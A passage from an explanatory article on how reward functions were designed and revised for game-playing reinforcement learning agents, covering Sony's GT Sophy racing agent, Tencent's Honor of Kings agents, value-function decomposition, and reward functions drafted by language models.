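The agents that had trained only against built-in drivers were too aggressive. Sony AI says this is because those drivers behave too much alike, so the agents never learned to deal with other kinds. The agents that had trained against aggressive opponents kept out of the way, which Sony AI calls a kind of "learned helplessness". These agents had found that driving close to another car was likely to end in a collision whatever they did.

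This experiment gives the best evidence on why the same penalty can produce a timid agent or a competitive one. All three groups had the same rewards, so the opponents caused the difference. When the agent is penalized for every collision, its expected penalty for driving near another car depends on its opponent's mistakes as well as its own.

The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The agent receives a reward of 20 for the ground gained in an attempt to pass, and a penalty of 200 for a collision. For simplicity, it receives the 20 whether or not it collides.

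| Agent and opponents | Chance that the agent causes a collision | Chance that the opponent does | Expected penalty | Net reward for trying to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy agent, careful opponents | 12% | 3% | 30 | −10 |
| Skilled agent, careful opponents | 2% | 3% | 10 | +10 |
| Skilled agent, aggressive opponents | 2% | 15% | 34 | −14 |

With the same penalty of 200, trying to pass is worthwhile only for the skilled agent among careful opponents. The first row corresponds to the early agents and the last to those trained against aggressive opponents. An agent that avoids other cars also gets less practice driving near them, so it can stay clumsy. The team countered this with practice situations that placed opponents near the agent throughout training.

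Sony AI likewise attributes the change since the first tests to better driving around other cars and better practice opponents. The driving improved with larger networks, a better learning algorithm, mixed practice situations and a better description of the other cars. An early version of that description resembled lidar, the laser scanning used on many self-driving cars. It cast up to two dozen rays from the agent's car and measured the distance to any car they hit. The agent could miss a car between two rays, and it could not tell from the distance alone whether the car ahead was braking.

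The team then tried dividing the space around the agent's car into a grid, with numbers for each cell describing the nearest car inside it. These numbers jumped when an opponent crossed from one cell to the next, even though the opponent had barely moved. The final version listed the cars ahead and the cars behind from nearest to farthest, with the position, velocity and acceleration of each. An agent that can tell early that the car ahead is braking can follow it closely with less risk.

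Sony AI illustrates the result with the reward the October agent predicts for each action when it is beside an opponent on a straight. When the agent is moved closer to the other car, it still prefers to drive straight on, but the reward it predicts for steering into the other car drops sharply. The agent had apparently learned to avoid causing a collision rather than to avoid other cars.

This explains the October agent better than the July one, which also had the new penalties but was still timid. The team says the July agent had practised against agents slightly worse than the human drivers. Its network was also smaller. Because the team changed so many things at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed to the October agent's confidence.

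### Sportsmanship or penalty avoidance

Peter Wurman, who led the project, called GT Sophy "the first real AI that we could call a good sport". An anonymous referee for Nature criticized the language of the first draft, writing that its several paragraphs on etiquette seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed, and that this should be stated directly.

The team replied that this was not strictly true, because racing allows some collisions and the criteria depend on context. That is a fair description of racing, but the referee's point holds for the reward, because its three terms cover only contact between cars and two of them are fixed penalties that ignore how serious the consequences are. *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, an outside summary of the research, likewise describes the problem as setting a collision penalty high enough to prevent dangerous driving without making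 drivers timid. The loopholes show that the team also had to decide which collisions to penalise.

J. Christian Gerdes, who had criticised the passing reward, took a more favourable view after the rematch, writing that the results showed respect for "the etiquette needed to drive safely with humans". There is good evidence for this in how the agent drove. In one October incident, for example, a GT Sophy car tried to pass on the outside, pulled back to avoid a collision and made a clean pass later. But an agent that only minimises penalties could drive the same way, so we can't tell from such incidents whether GT Sophy learned anything more.

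The ablation is stronger evidence. When the team removed the penalties, the unsporting driving came back, so the passing reward and the practice opponents did not produce good manners by themselves. A stricter test would use situations in which good manners reduce the agent's reward. For example, a considerate driver who accidentally knocks another car wide may slow down and give the place back. GT Sophy would lose progress and passing reward by doing so, and no other term would make up for the loss. Wurman and colleagues do not report GT Sophy giving a place back in this way.

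Human selection, as well as the reward, shaped the sportsmanship of the agent that raced in October. The team filtered its saved agents partly by their collisions. A committee then looked for those that seemed both competitive and well behaved, and test drivers raced against the finalists and gave their impressions. The team acknowledged to the referees that its measures only pointed toward good sportsmanship and that the criteria remained subjective.

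Sony AI hopes the work will help robots follow the unwritten rules of sharing space with people. Steven Shladover, who researches automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in Scientific American that the game has no cyclists, pedestrians or objects falling off trucks. His objection concerns real roads more than racing etiquette, but it is relevant to Sony AI's hope because GT Sophy learned restraint only towards other racing cars.

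Players have raced later versions of GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7. One contributor to the *Gran Turismo 7 Custom Race thread*, on the forum GTPlanet, preferred it in some ways to racing people online, partly because there is no network lag to exaggerate small collisions. The same player complained that a GT Sophy car returning to its ideal line often clips the front of the car behind with its rear bumper.

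The 2021 reward penalized this contact only lightly. Because the opponent is behind, the rear-end penalty is zero, and at Seaside and Maggiore only the small any-collision penalty applied. The 2021 agent also perceived each opponent as a single point, without a length or a front bumper. Either the reward or this perception could explain the fault if the later version shared it, although one player's account is not enough to tell how common the fault is.

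## Later agents and new ways to revise a hand-made reward, 2020 to 2026

Tencent, the company behind TStarBot-X, adapted much of OpenAI's Dota 2 reward for agents that play its own game, Honor of Kings. Sony kept revising GT Sophy's reward for Gran Turismo 7, and its researchers looked for ways to rely less on trial and error when doing so.

### Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings resembles Dota 2, with turrets in place of towers and a home base in place of the ancient. Ye, Liu and colleagues trained agents for the one-against-one version in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and named OpenAI's 2018 reward as their inspiration. Tencent's *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the agent for the five-against-five version. The table compares some of the reward weights.

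| Term | OpenAI Five, June 2018 | Honor of Kings, one against one | Honor of Kings, five against five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Experience | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Own health | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mana | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Killing a hero | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bonus for winning | 2.5 | none | 2.5 |

The sizes of the weights are only roughly comparable, because a unit of gold is not worth the same in both games, but their signs are easier to compare. The one-against-one agent had a negative weight for kills, as OpenAI Five did, and the five-against-five agent had a positive one. Tencent gave no reason for the change. It may have wanted to offset the lower weights on gold and experience, which reduce the indirect reward for a kill.

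The one-against-one reward had no separate term for winning. Its largest weight, 10, was for the health of the turrets and the home base, so the reward for winning came from wearing the base down. Ye and colleagues subtracted the opponent's reward from the agent's own, as OpenAI had.

Tencent's description of the health term for five against five is ambiguous because it gives the hero's health "to the fourth power" but no formula. Taken literally, a hero would lose 2.05 in reward when falling from full health to 75 per cent, but only 0.01 when falling from 25 per cent to zero. That is the opposite of OpenAI's curve, which uses the fourth power of the health a hero has lost, so Tencent's description may be shorthand for something similar.

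Like AlphaStar, the five-against-five agent learned separate value functions, here called value heads. Tencent sorted the reward terms into five groups, with one head for each:

- farming, which covers gold, experience, mana, attacks on neutral monsters and a tiny penalty for doing nothing;
- kills, deaths and assists, along with last hits, exposing invisible enemies and the bonuses for killing two powerful monsters;
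- damage, which covers the hero's own health and harm to enemy heroes;
- attacks on turrets and the enemy home base;
- winning.

The training program corrected each prediction using its own group's rewards, then combined the five predictions in a weighted sum. If the weights in that sum match those in the reward, this grouping leaves the agent's goal unchanged and only makes the return easier to predict. In Tencent's ablation, the agent with five predictions reached a higher Elo rating than a version with a single prediction, as in OpenAI Five, given the same training time and hardware. Tencent did not test the weights of individual reward terms.

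Tencent describes no equivalent of OpenAI's game-time weighting or team spirit, and no schedule for any reward weight. The reward for assists partly serves the same purpose as team spirit, because a hero gains when it helps a teammate make a kill. Later Honor of Kings environments kept the basic design. *Hokoff* (2024), a collection of recorded play for research, describes each hero's reward as a zero-sum weighted sum of terms, split among several heads.

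Ye and colleagues also kept the discount factor fixed, at 0.997. They gave its half-life as 46 seconds, but at the 133 milliseconds between actions in their matches it would be about 31. Both figures are near or below OpenAI's initial half-life. A short horizon matters less in the game Ye and colleagues used, because matches against professionals lasted about seven minutes.

Tencent did change the mix of heroes during training. It trained separate agents on fixed line-ups of ten heroes, merged them into one network, and then trained that network on random line-ups from a pool of 40. The resulting agent won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7 per cent of 642,047 matches against high-ranking players. These results show that a reward of this kind can support very strong play with more than twice as many heroes as OpenAI Five had, but not how much the reward contributed, because the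 training order and network also changed.

### Predicting each reward term separately

Tencent used separate predictions to help the agent learn, while Sony's researchers used them to find out which reward term was driving an agent's behaviour. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes Sony's method. Six of the seven researchers had also worked on GT Sophy.

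Their method works with a Q-function, which predicts the return if the agent takes a particular action now and follows its current policy afterwards. The reward is a weighted sum of terms, so the Q-function is too:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a).

Each Qᵢ predicts the future reward from one term, and wᵢ is that term's weight. An engineer can therefore inspect the prediction for each term in a given situation.

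A large prediction does not mean that a term matters to the decision. Suppose a racing agent beside a rival expects 480 from progress whether it steers straight on or into the other car. It expects −1 from collisions if it goes straight and −40 if it steers into the rival. Progress is by far the larger number, but the collision term decides the action. (These numbers are invented.)

MacGlashan and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call influence. They calculate how the full Q-function would push the agent's action, then remove one term and calculate it again. The term's influence is the size of the difference. Because the Q-function is a sum, this equals how steeply the weighted term changes with the action, so a term that predicts the same reward for every action has no influence.

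Their main example is Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged robot must cross ground with obstacles. The reward has terms for moving forward, falling over, using the motors and keeping the head steady. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, and early in training many robots learned to stand still.

The separate predictions showed why. The agent expected almost no reward from moving forward, and the penalty for falling influenced its actions more than the reward for progress did. That order reversed as the agent improved. The researchers therefore started the weight of the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. In ten trials, robots trained this way made more forward progress over the first 200,000 updates than robots with a constant weight of 1.

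The timing of the schedule is uncertain because MacGlashan and colleagues write that the weight came close to 1 after a million updates, but their published formula and settings would bring it above 0.96 after about 5,000. The benefit was faster learning, since the agent eventually learned to walk well with the original weights too.

GT Sophy's developers had met the same problem when large collision penalties made their agent pull over and wait. The schedule suggests that one remedy is to let an agent learn the rewarded behaviour before the penalty reaches full strength. Unlike OpenAI's changes to team spirit and the horizon, the schedule adjusted the weight of a single reward term. It also ended with the complete original reward, so it did not phase out shaping.

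A second test used Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The shaping terms for position, angle and speed still had a large influence late in training, which the researchers took as a possible sign of overreliance on shaping. The agent also predicted the landing reward poorly just before receiving it, with a correlation of only 0.521 between the prediction and the actual return. The simulator gives this reward only after the craft has lain still for many steps, and the agent's inputs did not include how long it had been still. Adding that input raised the correlation to 0.996. An engineer who looked only at the total reward might have adjusted the reward weights, which would not have fixed the problem.

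A simple version of the method performed significantly worse than the standard algorithm, and the version that matched or beat it ran at 26 training steps a second on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, compared with 174. The predictions also describe only the current policy, so an engineer cannot use them to predict how an agent will behave after retraining with new weights, which is what someone revising a reward most wants to know. All the examples are small test problems, so they give no direct evidence about racing.

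### Gran Turismo 7

Sony's later racing agents kept the core of the 2021 reward. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained a time-trial agent that uses a camera view of the track from the car. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* lists the reward terms of the GT Sophy agent that Sony used as its baseline for races in 2025.

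| Term | GT Sophy, 2021 | Vasco and colleagues, time trial | GT Sophy baseline, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Off course | At least three tyres out, times speed or speed squared | At least three tyres out, times speed | Longest time any one tyre was out |
| Wall contact | Times speed squared | Times speed | Yes |
| Tyre slip | Two of three tracks | No | No |
| Large steering changes | No | Yes | Yes |
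| Steering back and forth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passing | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Any collision | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Squared speed difference in a collision | If the agent hit a car ahead | Not needed | If a rule blames the agent |
| Unsporting collision | Sarthe only | Not needed | No |

The 2021 agent and the 2025 baseline both had eight reward terms, but Sony replaced the tyre-slip and unsporting-collision terms with two penalties for unsteady steering. One applies when an agent turns the wheel one way and then the other in consecutive steps, each time by more than a set angle. This penalty levels off for large movements. In races, the 2025 baseline also counts a car as off course when one tyre is out of bounds, rather than three.

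These changes made the reward less dependent on the track, since the 2021 version used different terms and formulas for different tracks. Sony has not published tests of the old terms against the new ones, so it is unclear whether the changes improved the agents' driving.

Vasco and colleagues tested their agent on three combinations of car and track, each with lap times from more than 130,000 human players. It beat the fastest human time on 94 per cent of its laps at Monza, 99.8 per cent at Tokyo and all of them at Spa. They also retrained GT Sophy with the same new reward and got similar lap times, so the reward works with a camera as well as with exact track data.

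*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended the camera-based approach to races. According to Sony AI, the agent consistently won from the back of a 20-car grid. At Tokyo it did better than GT Sophy because it could see which way an opponent's car was facing, whereas GT Sophy perceived each car as a point. Some faults that look like poor racing etiquette may therefore need better inputs rather than a heavier penalty.

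Sony released GT Sophy to players of Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, and the version in the game can now drive more than 500 kinds of car. The aim also changed, with Peter Wurman describing the goal of the March 2025 version as "an achievable, fun racing experience" for beginners as well as experts. Sony AI says it trained that version for better sportsmanship and temperament, but it has not published the reward weights or said which reward terms changed.

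Another option is to adjust the trained agent instead of its reward. Sony AI describes a 2024 method called Residual-MPPI, developed mainly at Berkeley, which adds a short-range planner to GT Sophy. The planner corrects the agent's actions to suit a new preference, such as driving more conservatively. It needed about 100 laps of data, while a method that learned the correction by reinforcement learning needed 80,000.

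### Rewards written by a language model

In 2026, Sony AI said the eight-term reward had taken years of iterative design. Wurman recalled how hard it was to find a configuration that made the agent "confident enough to hold its driving line" while respecting its opponents. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that algorithms for maximising a reward are the science of reinforcement learning and that choosing the reward is part of the art.

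*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses language models for much of the reward design. The researchers gave GPT-4o a one-sentence goal, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and a commented list of the quantities available in the game. The model first described a set of reward terms in words, then wrote code and weights for them.

Each run of the system had four rounds:

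1. GPT-4o wrote ten candidate rewards.
2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgments about which agents drove better.
3. The researchers trained an agent on each of the five for about a fifth of the usual time.
4. GPT-4.1, which can process images, compared every pair of agents from video and driving data, and a statistical model turned its choices into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watched the best agent and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used to revise the reward in the next round.

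The filter scores a reward by how often it ranks two drives in the same order as the earlier judgments. If the orders match for 8 of 10 pairs, the score is (2 × 8 − 10)/10 = 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The filter probably did little here, because it became reliable only after about 100 judgments and each run collected at most 40.

The image-reading model was more useful. It agreed with human judges on 74 per cent of pairs, and the judges agreed with one another on 79 per cent. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63 per cent.

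After the last round, the researchers trained an agent with the winning reward for the full time, about ten days. They repeated the whole process ten times and compared the resulting agents with GT Sophy in four-lap races at Maggiore, where each agent started last behind 19 built-in drivers. In one of the two alternatives in the table, only one reward was written per round. In the other, a language model's comments replaced the researcher's.

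| Result | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | | |
| Runs that finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | | |
| Average distance to the leader, best run (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The full system matched or beat the hand-made reward in speed in only three of ten runs. The 243 metres comes from the best of those runs, so the comparison favours the system. The human expert ranked in the top 5 per cent of players, well below the champions GT Sophy raced in 2021.

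The evidence on conduct is weaker. The researchers measured how long an agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the track. They trained five GT Sophy agents, took the worst figure on each measure as the limit, and moved any agent that exceeded a limit to last place. An agent could therefore pass while driving as badly as the worst GT Sophy on both measures. The researchers also kept only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance, which could hide a rare serious crash. No stewards judged the driving, and the opponents were built-in drivers, not people.

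Human comments had the most effect on conduct. Without them, seven of ten runs broke the limits, even though the language model had the same instructions about sportsmanship. This fits Sony's experience in 2021, when testers noticed faults that the team's written rules did not cover.

All 200 generated rewards in the analysis had the familiar terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91 per cent penalised jerky driving. But 58.5 per cent rewarded gaining a place and 15.5 per cent rewarded crossing the finish line, which GT Sophy's reward never did. Only 8.5 per cent rewarded closing the gap to the car ahead, the closest match to GT Sophy's passing bonus. More than half rewarded staying near the centre line, although a fast driver uses the full width of the track.

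The language model saved the engineers' time but still required trial and error. Before the final training, each run trained 20 agents for about two days each, or about 40 days on a single set of machines.

The weights mattered more than the choice of terms. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match their best one, nearly all of the rewards agreed with it almost perfectly. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* builds on this by learning some of the weights in a Gran Turismo reward from preference labels, while engineers still define the terms.

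Close agreement between two rewards does not guarantee similar driving. In the 2025 study, researchers adjusted the reward weights from two poor runs to match the best reward, then retrained the agents. One agent improved. The other finished higher than before but collided more often, even though its reward was almost perfectly correlated with the best one.
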